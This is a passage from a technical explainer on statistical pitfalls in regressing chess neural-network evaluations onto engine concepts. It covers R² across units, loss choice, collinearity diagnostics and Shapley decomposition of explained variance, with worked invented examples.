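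Position 5 causes most of the difference. Its residual of 600 centipawns makes up 92% of the squared error in centipawns but less than 5% in expected score, because 900 and 1,500 centipawns are both almost certain wins. Without position 5, R² is about 0.82 in centipawns and 0.78 in expected score, so the order reverses. Neither unit always gives the higher R², so no correction factor can convert one R² into the other.

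Statisticians have warned for decades against comparing R² across transformed scales. Scott and Wild (1991), in *Transformations and R²*, give a real example of two models that are identical for practical purposes but have very different R² values on their transformed scales. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* adds that R² can easily fall when a transformation makes the model's assumptions hold better. An R² of 87% in expected score therefore doesn't show a better explanation than an R² of 73% in centipawns.

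If both sets of predictions are available, the analyst can convert them to the same unit and compare them on the same positions. According to *Transformations, regression geometry and R2*, most R² variants proposed for transformed targets work this way, by comparing actual and fitted values after undoing the transformation. The published percentages alone are not enough for a comparison.

### Squared and absolute error

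Fitting a formula with squared error pulls its predictions toward the average of the target values, while absolute error pulls them toward the median. Suppose five positions have identical concept scores, each with the side to move a knight ahead, and the network evaluates them at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and −0.4. In the last one, the opponent has a strong attack that none of the concepts measures. The formula must give all five the same number, and the best choice is the average, 0.4, under squared error and the median, 0.6, under absolute error.

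The prediction of 0.6 is at least as close as 0.4 in four of the five positions, and its mean absolute error is 0.24 compared with 0.32. Yet its R² on these positions is −0.24, while the average scores exactly 0. R² counts squared errors, so on the positions used for fitting, a formula fitted by absolute error can never beat the same formula fitted by squared error. Its R² understates what the concepts could reach. An analyst who fits by absolute error can report a matching measure alongside:

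$$1-\frac{\sum|v-\hat v|}{\sum|v-\operatorname{median}(v)|}$$

The median also has the advantage that half the positions still lie above it after any change of units that preserves their order. Averages don't convert this way. The average of 0 and 1,000 centipawns is 500, which Lichess's curve converts to an expected score of 0.86, but the average of the two expected scores is 0.74. A formula that predicts average centipawns correctly can therefore give the wrong average expected score.

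Some analysts use the Huber loss, which squares small errors and counts errors beyond a threshold only in proportion to their size. Tang and colleagues switched to it because squared error gave a few extreme piece values too much weight relative to typical ones. The mean absolute error of their simplest models fell from about 133 centipawns to 78. They also changed several other things, including how they scaled the targets, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the loss. In addition, they judged the models by mean absolute error, which favours a loss that behaves more like absolute error. Capping the extreme piece values, about 1.6% of the total, reduced the error by at most 3 centipawns.

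### Why squared error might underestimate piece weights

In the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues say they chose absolute error because squared error "systematically underestimated piece weights". They don't explain why it did, give figures, or say what the weights were too low compared with. The explanations below are inferences, checked only against invented numbers.

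Saturation, the flattening of the value near ±1, can't be the whole explanation. The formula already contains a tanh, so if the network's value were exactly a tanh of the piece counts, either loss would recover the right weights. Saturation alone would shrink the weights only if the network's values flattened differently from a tanh, or if the comparison had used a straight line.

Missing concepts are a better explanation. Suppose an extra knight adds 0.6 to the sum inside the tanh, and factors that piece counts don't capture add 0.8, 0 or −0.8, equally often. The value is then 0.89, 0.54 or −0.20. The median is 0.54, which corresponds to the correct weight of 0.6, but the average is 0.41, which corresponds to 0.43. Because tanh flattens toward 1, the positive additions raise the value less than the negative ones lower it. Saturation therefore lowers the average only in combination with the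 scatter.

With the same scatter, the weight of a pawn falls from 0.2 to 0.14 and that of a queen from 1.8 to 1.47. All the weights shrink, but the queen's shrinks by the smallest proportion, so its value rises from 9 pawns to more than 10. Missing concepts of this kind could therefore explain low raw weights, but not low piece values after dividing by the pawn weight.

Outliers from unfinished exchanges could explain those. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a piece count puts White a queen ahead in a level position. Such positions do occur in the team's data. The journal version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes twelve extreme errors in favour of White by its probe for Stockfish 8's score. In all twelve, Black's queen could be recaptured as part of an exchange. These errors don't show how common such positions are.

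Suppose a fifth of the positions with an extra queen are unfinished exchanges with a value of 0, while the rest have a value of 0.95. Squared error then gives the queen a weight of about 1.00, and absolute error gives it 1.83. For knights, with 0.54 as the usual value and the same fifth at 0, the weights are 0.46 and 0.60. The queen's weight is about three times the knight's under absolute error and about twice under squared error. If the team meant that the pieces' weights were too low relative to pawns, unfinished exchanges are the most likely of the three explanations.

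An analyst with access to a network such as Leela's could test this by fitting the weights under each loss on the same positions, then again after removing every position with a capture pending. If exchanges are responsible, the two sets of weights should move closer together after the removal. If missing concepts are responsible, the gap should narrow as the analyst adds mobility, king safety and other terms. The analyst should also run the fitting code on artificial values made from known weights, since a bug in the code would look like a real result.

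The missing details also matter because, if the team judged the weights too low for falling short of the textbook values, the later agreement with those values is partly a product of the choice of loss. The agreement probably doesn't depend entirely on the loss, because *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) also found ratios close to the textbook ones using squared error, though its target was game results.

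### Game results contain chance

Tomašev and colleagues fitted a tanh of piece-count differences to the results of AlphaZero's self-play games. As they point out, AlphaZero's own training also used squared error against game results, so the value is the network's estimate of the average result. If that estimate were perfect, the following would hold for a game result $z$, a value $v$ and a prediction $\hat v$:

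$$E(z-\hat v)^2 = E(z-v)^2 + E(v-\hat v)^2$$

The first term on the right is due to chance, and the weights don't affect it. Given enough games from the same positions, the weights that best predict the results then also best predict the network's value. Real value networks are imperfect, so the two sets of weights will differ somewhat.

The values of R² differ much more. Suppose half the positions in a set have a true value of +0.5, with 60% wins, 30% draws and 10% losses, and the other half have a true value of −0.5, with the win and loss rates swapped. The variance of the true values is 0.25. The variance of the results is 0.70, because individual games also vary by chance. A perfect prediction of the value would have an R² of 1 against the value but only 0.36 against the results. A formula that explains 80% of the variance in the value would have an R² of 0.29 against the results, which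 looks low but is 80% of the maximum possible.

A network's own value contains no such chance, because the same input always produces the same number. Anything the concepts fail to explain comes from missing concepts, a wrong curve or poorly fitted weights. AlphaZero's input also includes the preceding positions, and concepts computed from the current board can't capture their effect. Evaluations from a search can vary. Tang and colleagues note that Stockfish doesn't always return the same evaluation when it runs on several processor threads, so a target of that kind contains a little noise.

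Absolute error is a poor choice for game results. The median of a set of results can only be a loss, a draw or a win. With 40% wins, 35% draws and 25% losses the median is a draw, and with 60% wins it is a win, so the fit is pushed towards whole results and away from the chances in between. Squared error works, and so does cross-entropy, the usual loss in logistic regression:

$$-\big[y\log\hat s+(1-y)\log(1-\hat s)\big]$$

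Here $y$ is the points scored and $\hat s$ is the predicted expected score. *TL;DR*, written by a programmer with a background in statistics, calls squared error odd for a target between 0 and 1 and prefers a divergence between probabilities, which leads to the same weights as cross-entropy. Squared error and cross-entropy are both minimized on average by predicting the mean score, but cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes far more. For a game that ends in a loss, moving the prediction from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the squared error by about a fifth and doubles the cross-entropy. Two logistic fits can therefore disagree because one used squared error and the other used a standard statistics package, which minimizes cross-entropy. The code in the forum thread *How do NNUEs self train?* converts centipawns with a scaled S-shaped curve and squares the difference from the result.

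The script in Korzh's *How to calculate piece weights with logistic regression?*, a post asking for help, removes drawn games before fitting. The fit then estimates the chance of winning given that somebody wins, which is neither the expected score nor the win probability. With 60% wins, 30% draws and 10% losses, the expected score is 0.75, but the share of wins among decisive games is 0.86. On the log-odds scale these are 1.10 and 1.79, so the weights come out too large, by a factor that varies with the drawing rate. Korzh's first results were strange because the data also counted the letters that record castling rights as extra queens and kings. Counting the pieces in the starting position quickly reveals that mistake.

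### Checks that survive a change of unit

Rank correlation measures how closely the formula's ordering of the positions matches the network's, regardless of the size of the evaluations. In the five-position example, only positions 1 and 2 are in the wrong order. Spearman's rank correlation, computed from the differences in rank, is therefore 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24), or 0.9. It is the same in centipawns, in expected score and under any other conversion that always gives the higher evaluation the higher score.

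Stockfish's conversion to win, draw and loss probabilities doesn't meet that condition, because it also depends on material. With the September 2026 parameters, 50 displayed centipawns on a full board correspond to an expected score of 0.56, while 55 centipawns in an endgame with a material count of 17 correspond to 0.54. The endgame therefore ranks higher in centipawns but lower in expected score. Rank correlation also doesn't depend on scale. A formula that makes every advantage ten times too large still gets a perfect rank correlation if the order is right, so rank correlation can't replace a measure of error.

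For the error itself, the simplest remedy is to report it in both units. The mean absolute error in the example is 180 centipawns, or 0.055 in expected score. A reader who sees only the first figure would think the formula poor, and a reader who sees only the second might think it good. Splitting the error by the size of the network's evaluation shows where each impression comes from:

| Network's evaluation | Positions | Mean absolute error (cp) | Mean absolute error (expected score) |
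|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 cp | 1, 2 | 100 | 0.091 |
| 200 to 600 cp | 3, 4 | 50 | 0.031 |
| Above 600 cp | 5 | 600 | 0.031 |

An average error of 50 centipawns in the middle band changes the expected score as much as an error of 600 centipawns in the top band. In terms of expected score, the formula's main weakness is in level positions, where it is off by 0.09.

Grouping positions into bands by the network's evaluation makes the formula look too cautious in the top band even if its curve is right, because that band includes many positions that the network rates higher than their concepts suggest. To check the curve, the analyst should instead band the positions by predicted evaluation and average the signed residuals in each band. For a squared-error fit with the right curve, these averages should all be close to zero. A straight line fitted to tanh-shaped values clearly fails this check,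 because its predictions are too small for modest advantages and too large for decisive ones.

R² is not useful inside a band because the evaluations there vary so little. In a University of Virginia Library simulation, narrowing the predictor's range lowers R² from 0.94 to 0.15 while the mean squared error stays at 0.65.

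## Detecting correlated evaluation terms

Chess concepts rarely change one at a time. When a player wins a knight, the material difference goes up, and the mobility difference usually does too, because the opponent has one fewer piece to move. The player's king may also be safer with one attacker gone. If concepts rise and fall together like this throughout a position set, a regression can predict the network's value well and still leave the individual weights poorly determined. This correlation between concepts is called collinearity, and it can reverse the sign of a weight while R² stays almost the same.

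### Where the overlap comes from

Some concepts overlap by definition. The preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* lists both Stockfish 8's separate terms and its total evaluation as concepts. A University of Vermont page reproduces code for Stockfish's middlegame evaluation, which is a sum of terms. If a regression includes the total and all its terms, adding any number to every term's weight and subtracting it from the total's weight leaves every prediction unchanged, so infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well.

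In practice the total differs slightly from a plain sum. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis on a self-taught chess engine, lists a separate part for drawish positions in Stockfish's evaluation at the time. A small difference like this is enough for the software to return one set of weights without a warning, even though a slightly different sample could give a very different set.

The difference between White's and Black's scores for a term likewise adds no information to the two scores, so a model can include any two of the three but not all of them. It is easy to include all three by mistake because the engine's printout, in a later copy of the code (*nlproject / src /evaluate.cpp*), shows them side by side. The AlphaZero team used only the differences in its value regression.

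Material and imbalance both depend on piece counts, but they don't always rise together. According to the Lichess page *Value of pieces*, imbalance gives a score to pairs of pieces, either two of a side's own or one of its own with one of the opponent's. Suppose each pairing of a side's own knight and pawn scores 5 points. A side with two knights and six pawns gets 60 points, and a seventh pawn makes it 70, so the extra pawn raises both material and imbalance. If the score were negative, the extra pawn would raise material but lower imbalance. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish - material balance/imbalance evaluation* thought that the imbalance coefficients made it hard to adjust even the bishop's basic value, because doing so might affect the values of other pieces.

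The other terms share pieces too. As Lai explains, Stockfish adds up mobility piece by piece and ignores squares that a less valuable enemy piece controls. An extra black knight therefore adds to Black's material and mobility, takes squares away from White's queen, and may attack squares around White's king. Even Claude Shannon's formula of 1949, reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* page, has this kind of overlap. It gives 9 points for a queen and 0.1 for each legal move, so a queen in the centre of an empty board earns another 2.7 points for its 27 moves. The wiki advises engine builders who tune weights to keep features independent, but adds that this is not always simple.

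Other correlations come from the way people play. A player who is outplaying the opponent tends to gain material, space and threats together. A player who sacrifices a pawn for an attack gives up material in return for mobility and threats, which lowers the correlation between material and threats. The size of this correlation therefore depends on the position set.

Some concepts are impossible to separate even by editing a position. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its own king. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so "the queen can be captured" can't change without "in check" changing too.

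### How a small change reverses a sign

Suppose that in some position set material and mobility correlate at 0.8. Material correlates with the network's value at 0.7 and mobility at 0.6. To keep the arithmetic short, the model is a straight line fitted by squared error, and the analyst has divided the value as well as both concepts by their standard deviations. With $r_{12}$ for the correlation between the concepts, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for their correlations with the value, the weights are

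$$w_1=\frac{r_1-r_{12}r_2}{1-r_{12}^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{r_2-r_{12}r_1}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

Material gets (0.7 − 0.48)/0.36, or 0.61, and mobility gets (0.6 − 0.56)/0.36, or 0.11. R² is $w_1r_1 + w_2r_2$, which comes to 0.494.

If mobility correlated with the value at 0.54 instead of 0.60, its weight would be negative:

| | Mobility–value correlation 0.60 | Mobility–value correlation 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
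| Weight of material | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Weight of mobility | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| R² | 0.494 | 0.491 |

In the second set of results, positions with more mobility still have clearly higher values, but an author might write that the network penalizes mobility because its weight is negative. The weight's sign depends on whether mobility's correlation with the value is above or below 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, the correlation it would have if it were connected to the value only through material. The weight is the difference from 0.56 divided by 0.36, which magnifies that difference 2.8 times.

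### The variance inflation factor

The variance inflation factor, or VIF, is the usual warning sign. To calculate it for one concept, the analyst regresses that concept on all the others and takes the R² of this regression, $R_j^2$:

$$\text{VIF}_j=\frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

*Measuring the severity of multi-collinearity in high dimensions* (2022) describes the VIF as the factor by which collinearity inflates the variance of a fitted weight. In the example, $R_j^2$ is 0.64, so the VIF is 2.8 for both concepts, and each weight's standard error is 1.7 times what it would be without the correlation. The VIF is calculated without the network's value, so it is the same in both columns of the table.

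Most analysts would accept a VIF of 2.8. *Heckman-Selection or Two-Part models for alcohol studies?* (2021), for example, treats any VIF from 1 to 5 as acceptable. Two concepts have to correlate at about 0.89 before the VIF reaches 5, and at 0.95 before it reaches 10, another common limit.

Low pairwise correlations do not guarantee a low VIF. If six uncorrelated terms have equal spread, each correlates with their sum at only 0.41, but the sum depends exactly on the six terms, so its VIF is infinite. The VIF doesn't show which concepts a term overlaps with, or how many separate overlaps there are.

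It also does not account for sample size. In the example, the standard error of each weight is about 0.04 with 1,000 independent positions and 0.004 with 100,000. With the larger sample, chance could hardly lower the correlation between mobility and the value from 0.60 to 0.54. A different source of positions or a different definition of mobility could, and collecting more positions of the same kind does not protect against either.

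### The condition number

The condition number measures collinearity across the whole set of concepts. To calculate it, the analyst puts the concept scores in a table $X$ with one row per position, adds a column of ones for the constant, and rescales every column to unit length. The condition number is the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $X^{\mathsf T}X$. It is 1 when the columns are orthogonal.

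In the example the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the condition number is 3. The data determine the sum of the two weights best and their difference worst, and a condition number of 3 means that the standard error of the difference is three times that of the sum. With 1,000 positions, the standard errors are about 0.07 for the difference and 0.02 for the sum.

Rescaling the columns is essential. Suppose two concepts are uncorrelated, one measured in centipawns with a standard deviation of 300 and the other equal to 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. After subtracting their averages, the analyst gets a condition number of 600 without rescaling and 1 with it.

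The condition number can also reveal a link between a concept and the constant, which the VIF misses. Suppose an analyst uses White's own mobility instead of the difference between the two sides, and it averages 30 squares with a standard deviation of 6. Its VIF as the only concept is 1, but its condition number with the constant is about 10. *multiColl* (2019), which documents a statistics package, includes a real data set in which the condition number is 53 but the VIFs detect no collinearity. This is mostly harmless for chess terms, because differences between the two sides average close to zero, and subtracting a concept's average changes the constant but not the concept's weight.

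With the usual cut-offs, concepts have to be even more strongly correlated for the condition number to flag them than for the VIF to do so. *multiColl* treats values from 20 to 30 as moderate collinearity and values above 30 as problematic. Two concepts have to correlate at 0.998 to reach 30.

These cut-offs are conventions. García-García, Bazán Guzmán and Salmerón-Gómez (2026), in *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models*, reviewed 120 published applications of methods for handling collinearity. Of the 100 that reported a condition number or a similar measure, 61% gave no threshold. The rest mostly used 10, 30 or 100. One used 1,000, and another used 30 for its first data set and 10 for its second without explaining why.

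### Checking a tanh fit

With a tanh, decided positions have little influence on the weights, because changing a weight barely alters their predictions. In a squared-error fit, each position counts in proportion to the square of the tanh's slope, $(1-\hat v^2)^2$. A position with a predicted value of 0 counts fully, and one with a predicted value of 0.96 counts about 0.6% as much.

In four invented positions that are close to level, the differences in material and mobility are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the two concepts are uncorrelated. Adding two decided positions, (5, 5) and (−5, −5), gives a correlation of 0.93 over all six and a VIF of 7. But if each concept has a weight of 0.2 inside the tanh, the decided positions have predicted values of about ±0.96, where the tanh is nearly flat, so they have little influence on the fit. After weighting the positions by that influence,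 the correlation is −0.08 and the VIF is 1. The unweighted correlation would wrongly suggest that the fit cannot separate the two concepts well.

García-García and colleagues also report an earlier finding that very unequal weights can cause severe collinearity even among unrelated concepts. They recommend applying the weights first, then scaling the columns to unit length, and keeping the constant term. Of the 120 applications they reviewed, 36 reported a diagnostic without stating whether it came from the weighted or the unweighted table. For a fit by absolute error, such as AlphaZero's, the formula for the weights is only approximate, and refitting on resampled data is a safer check.

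### Three practical checks

A good first step is to compute the correlation matrix with the network's value as an extra column. Comparing that column with the weights shows when a concept has a positive correlation with the value but a negative weight. The analyst can multiply correlations as in the example to see how close a weight is to changing sign, although this is only a rough guide with more than two concepts.

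As the next check, the analyst refits the model on several hundred resamples of the games. Each resample contains as many games as the original set, drawn at random with replacement, and keeps each game's positions together. Resampling single positions would make the weights look too certain if the set has many positions from each game. The AlphaZero team's 100,000 fitting positions came from about as many games, so it would make little difference there which method they used.

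The refitted weights are worth plotting against each other as well as one at a time. In the example, the material and mobility weights from different resamples would correlate at −0.8, so when material's weight is high, mobility's tends to be low. This is a reason to report their combined effect and to be cautious about each weight alone.

Resampling only measures variation due to chance, so the analyst should also repeat the fit with other defensible choices, such as a different source of games or a different engine's definition of mobility.

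Finally, the analyst can drop one concept at a time and see how the remaining weights change. Dropping mobility raises material's weight from 0.61 to 0.70, while dropping material raises mobility's weight from 0.11 to 0.60. The large second increase shows that mobility's low original weight depended on material being in the model. How much R² to attribute to each concept is a separate question, since the two can explain much of the same variance.

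### Ridge and L1 penalties

Analysts often respond to collinearity by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty (also called the lasso) penalises the sum of their absolute values. The L1 penalty is different from the L1 loss in the AlphaZero value regression, which measures prediction errors. That regression had no penalty on its weights, but the team's probes of the network's layers had an L1 penalty.

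Ridge and L1 penalties treat overlapping concepts differently. Suppose a model contains the same concept twice, and good predictions need a combined weight of 0.6. The ridge penalty is 0.6² = 0.36 if one copy gets all the weight and 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the two share it evenly, so ridge splits it. The L1 penalty is 0.6 either way. When two concepts are nearly identical, tiny differences in the data can therefore determine which one an L1 fit keeps.

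This table applies both penalties to the example, with a strength of 0.2 for ridge and 0.4 for L1, added to the mean squared error:

| Method | Weights when mobility–value correlation is 0.60 | R² | Weights when it is 0.54 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | material 0.61, mobility 0.11 | 0.49 | material 0.74, mobility −0.06 | 0.49 |
| Ridge | material 0.45, mobility 0.20 | 0.48 | material 0.51, mobility 0.11 | 0.47 |
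| L1 | material 0.50, mobility 0 | 0.45 | material 0.50, mobility 0 | 0.45 |

Ridge keeps mobility's weight positive and about halves the change between the two cases. But its penalty biases the weights by pulling them towards each other, so 0.20 no longer estimates the effect of mobility with material held fixed. The L1 weights don't change at all, but a reader who sees a weight of 0 for mobility might conclude that it is unrelated to the value, even though their correlation is 0.60 or 0.54.

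McGrath and colleagues describe a similar risk in their probes. If part of the network marks the square on which a queen can be captured, an L1 penalty may keep weights only for the squares where this happens most often. The probe then misses captures on other squares, even though the network encodes them.

An elastic net combines the ridge and lasso penalties, which usually keeps groups of correlated concepts together while dropping useless ones. With any of these methods, the report should give the strength of the penalty and the weights fitted without it. A penalty makes the weights more stable, but it can't separate the effects of correlated concepts if the positions don't contain enough information to do so.

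### The negative weight on imbalance

In the preprint, the weight on imbalance in AlphaZero's value regression is small and negative. In the journal version, it is roughly zero by the end of training. Stockfish 8 gives a higher imbalance score to the side with the better combination of pieces, for example two bishops against a bishop and a knight. Taken literally, a negative weight means that the network rates the side with the better combination slightly lower when the other five terms are equal. McGrath and colleagues conclude only that imbalance contributes negligibly to a linear prediction of the value. In describing the regression, they report no correlations among the six terms and don't test why the weight is so small.

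The negative weight on imbalance could come from overlap with material, even if the overlap is weak. If imbalance correlated with material at 0.3 and material with the value at 0.7, imbalance would need a correlation above 0.21 with the value to get a positive weight. At 0.20, its weight in a two-concept model would be −0.01, with a VIF of only 1.1. The negative weight could also correct a fault in the material score. If Stockfish overrates rooks compared with AlphaZero, and imbalance rises with extra rooks, a negative weight on imbalance would improve the predictions by removing the excess. The network's evaluation might still rise with good piece combinations.

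Another possibility is that the network's value doesn't depend on piece combinations beyond a count of the pieces. The decline of imbalance information in the later layers is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. McGrath and colleagues point out that the network may have used the information earlier and then discarded it, or may have stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The concept may also be badly defined for this purpose. AlphaZero may take piece combinations into account but weigh them differently from Stockfish 8, as earlier analysis of its games cited in the preprint suggested. A single score built from Stockfish's coefficients can miss this if, for example, AlphaZero values the bishop pair more than Stockfish does and knights with many pawns less.

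Simply dropping material from the model wouldn't settle the matter. Imbalance would probably gain a positive weight in its place even if the network did nothing except count pieces, because the two terms are related. Two other changes to the model would be more useful. The analyst can replace the material score with the five differences in piece counts, so that the fit chooses its own piece values. The analyst can then replace imbalance with separate terms for particular combinations, such as the bishop pair or the number of knights times the number of pawns, and fit their weights to the network. The three explanations lead to different expected results:

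| Explanation | Weight of imbalance alongside piece counts | Gain on new positions from fitted combination terms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with material | clearly positive | yes |
| The network doesn't use combinations | about zero | no |
| Stockfish's definition doesn't suit the network | about zero or negative | yes |

Real results could be mixed, particularly because the value of a piece combination changes between the middlegame and the endgame. It would therefore make sense to fit the two phases separately. Outsiders can run the test on Leela's network. They can also measure the overlap among the six terms without any network, using only Stockfish 8 and a large collection of human games.

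A more direct test would be to change the network's internal activity and check whether the value changes. Sandmann and colleagues did something like this for Leela's choice of moves. When they pushed the network away from its tendency toward safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the puzzle solutions that its final output had dropped. A regression could not have shown that this tendency was causing the errors. But McGrath and colleagues warn that altering activations can push a network far outside its normal operation, so the resulting value may mean little.

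### When collinearity matters

Collinearity doesn't invalidate the whole regression, though analysts sometimes treat it as if it did. García-García and colleagues note that it doesn't necessarily harm a model's predictions, and the example supports this, with an R² of 0.494 in one case and 0.491 in the other. Correlations among a set of concepts therefore don't prevent us from measuring how much of the value they explain together, on positions like those in the sample.

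The qualification about similar positions matters because the two sets of weights can give different predictions for other positions. If material and mobility are both one standard deviation above average, the weights 0.61 and 0.11 predict a value 0.72 standard deviations above average, and the weights 0.74 and −0.06 predict 0.69. If material is one standard deviation above average and mobility one below, the predictions are 0.50 and 0.80.

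If two concepts follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8, they differ by two standard deviations or more in only about one position in 600. Such positions have almost no effect on R², but they include the sacrifices and the extra pawns in cramped positions that chess players most want explained. Any claim that the network gives one concept more weight than the other also depends on them, because only positions where the concepts disagree can separate their weights.

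## Dividing the explained share among correlated terms

In the two-concept example, material and mobility correlate at 0.8 and together explain 0.494 of the variance in the network's value. The common rules for dividing the 0.494 between the two concepts give mobility anything from 0.004 to 0.36.

If the concepts were uncorrelated, R² would be the sum of what each concept explains alone, as *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) points out, and the choice of rule wouldn't matter. When two concepts are correlated, part of the engine's evaluation can be predicted from either one, and the rules differ in how they treat this shared part. In the formulas below, $R^2(S)$ is the R² of a model fitted from scratch with only the concepts in the set $S$.

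### Alone, last or in a fixed order

The simplest measure is the R² of a concept alone, $R^2(\{j\})$. In a straight-line fit it equals the squared correlation with the value, so material gets 0.7² = 0.49 and mobility gets 0.6² = 0.36. Each figure measures how well an analyst could predict the value from that concept alone. They add up to 0.85, far more than the 0.494 that the two concepts explain together, because both include the shared part.

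The unique share is what the model loses when the analyst removes the concept and refits the rest:

$$U_j = R^2(\text{all}) - R^2(\text{all except } j)$$

Material's unique share is 0.494 − 0.36 = 0.134, and mobility's is 0.494 − 0.49 = 0.004. In a linear fit with all variables measured in standard deviations, the unique share also equals the squared weight divided by the variance inflation factor, $w_j^2/\text{VIF}_j$. For mobility, 0.111²/2.78 is also 0.004. A concept with a large weight can therefore have a tiny unique share if the other concepts predict it well. Unique shares leave out the shared part, so here they add up to only 0.139 of the 0.494 explained.

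Many analysts add the concepts one by one and credit each with the resulting rise in R². If material enters first, it gets 0.49 and mobility gets 0.004. If mobility enters first, it gets 0.36 and material gets 0.134. The gains add up to 0.494 in either order, but the concept that enters first gets credit for all of the R² the two share. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls this a "first come first serve system".

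A fixed order is reasonable if the analyst has a reason for it that doesn't come from the data. For example, a coach might ask how much mobility adds for a player who has already counted the pieces, and the answer is 0.004. The order in which Stockfish prints its terms isn't a good reason. Nor is the order chosen by automatic selection software, which puts the strongest single predictor first and so credits that concept with all the explanatory power it shares with the others.

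### Reporting the shared part as shared

Commonality analysis doesn't assign the shared part to anyone. For two concepts it is

$$C = R^2(\{1\}) + R^2(\{2\}) - R^2(\{1,2\})$$

In the example, $C$ is 0.49 + 0.36 − 0.494, or 0.356. The analyst reports 0.134 for material only, 0.004 for mobility only and 0.356 that could belong to either. About 72% of what the model explains therefore can't be credited to one concept from these positions. This is the most transparent way to report the split, and with two or three concepts it is short enough to print.

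This breakdown of the explained share soon becomes unreadable as concepts are added, because every combination of concepts has its own part. Six evaluation terms give 63 parts, and thirteen give 8,191.

The shared part can also be negative. Suppose a position set consists largely of sacrifices, so that material and mobility correlate at −0.5, and each correlates with the value at 0.4. Alone, each concept explains 0.16. Together they explain 0.64, because a side that is a pawn down often has more active pieces to compensate, which material alone doesn't capture. The shared part is 0.16 + 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.32. The negative figure means that each concept predicts better when the other is in the model, so it can't be read as an amount of variance. Here each concept's unique share, 0.48, exceeds the 0.16 it explains alone.

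### Shapley shares

A Shapley share is a concept's gain in R² averaged over every order in which the analyst could add the concepts. With $p$ concepts the formula is

$$\varphi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[R^2(S\cup\{j\})-R^2(S)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the full list of concepts, $S$ runs over every subset of $P$ that leaves out concept $j$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the concepts in $S$ come before $j$. With two concepts there are two orders. Material adds 0.49 to the explained share when it enters first and 0.134 when it enters second, for an average of 0.312. Mobility adds 0.36 when it enters first and 0.004 when it enters second, for an average of 0.182.

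| Rule | Material | Mobility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² alone | 0.490 | 0.360 | 0.850 |
| Unique share | 0.134 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Fixed order, material first | 0.490 | 0.004 | 0.494 |
| Fixed order, mobility first | 0.134 | 0.360 | 0.494 |
| Shapley share | 0.312 | 0.182 | 0.494 |

Giving each concept its unique share plus half of the shared 0.356 produces the same figures. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes this equal split for two inputs. With more than two concepts, each part of a commonality analysis is divided equally among the concepts that share it.

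Lloyd Shapley proposed the averaging in 1953 as a way of dividing the winnings of a group of players. Statisticians arrived at it separately. According to BHT Berlin's web page for *relaimpo*, a software package by the statistician Ulrike Groemping, the first known mention in regression is in a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. The page adds that researchers in other fields later reinvented the method under names such as "Shapley value regression" and "dominance analysis". Software often labels it LMG after the textbook. Owen and Prieur (2016) confirm in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that LMG is the Shapley value with R² as the winnings.

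The calculation requires a fit for every subset of the concepts, which is 64 fits for six concepts and 8,192 for thirteen. Linear least-squares fits take seconds in total because each needs only the correlations. Tanh fits take longer, so the analyst may prefer to average over a random sample of the orders in which concepts can be added.

Fits with a tanh also need a carefully chosen measure of fit. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) explains that any suitable measure can take the place of R². The measure should be zero for a model with no concepts, or the shares won't add up to the total. R² meets that condition when the fit uses squared error, because a model without concepts then predicts the average. With absolute error, such a model predicts the median, and its R² is usually a little below zero. An analyst who minimizes absolute error, as the AlphaZero team did,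 can instead divide up the corresponding measure based on absolute errors. On new positions, a useless concept may get a slightly negative share because its weight was fitted to chance patterns in the fitting set.

### A negative weight with a positive share

When mobility's correlation with the value is 0.54, mobility has a weight of −0.06 but a Shapley share of 0.146. The table shows this case and three others; the four differ only in that correlation.

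| Mobility–value correlation | Weight of mobility | Unique share | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | −0.06 | 0.001 | 0.146 |
| 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.157 |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.182 |
| 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.028 | 0.232 |

The weight and the Shapley share in the top row are both correct. The weight compares positions with the same material, where the more mobile side has a very slightly lower value. The Shapley share averages the gain from adding mobility to the model second (0.001) and first (0.292). Without material in the model, more mobility goes with a higher value and predicts it fairly well.

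A share of the R², such as 0.146 for mobility, doesn't show whether more mobility raises or lowers the prediction. The weights show the direction but not how much the concepts overlap, so a paper should report the shares and weights together.

The Shapley share is also much steadier than the weight as the correlation changes, which makes it attractive to anyone whose weights flip sign between samples. But this steadiness comes from the averaging. As with a ridge fit, it adds no information about mobility's separate effect.

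### Comparing concepts in every context

Suppose the analyst adds a third concept, king safety, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the value and is uncorrelated with the other two concepts. R² rises to 0.744. King safety contributes 0.25 whatever order the concepts are added in, so every rule gives it a share of 0.25. That is larger than mobility's Shapley share of 0.182, even though mobility alone explains 0.36.

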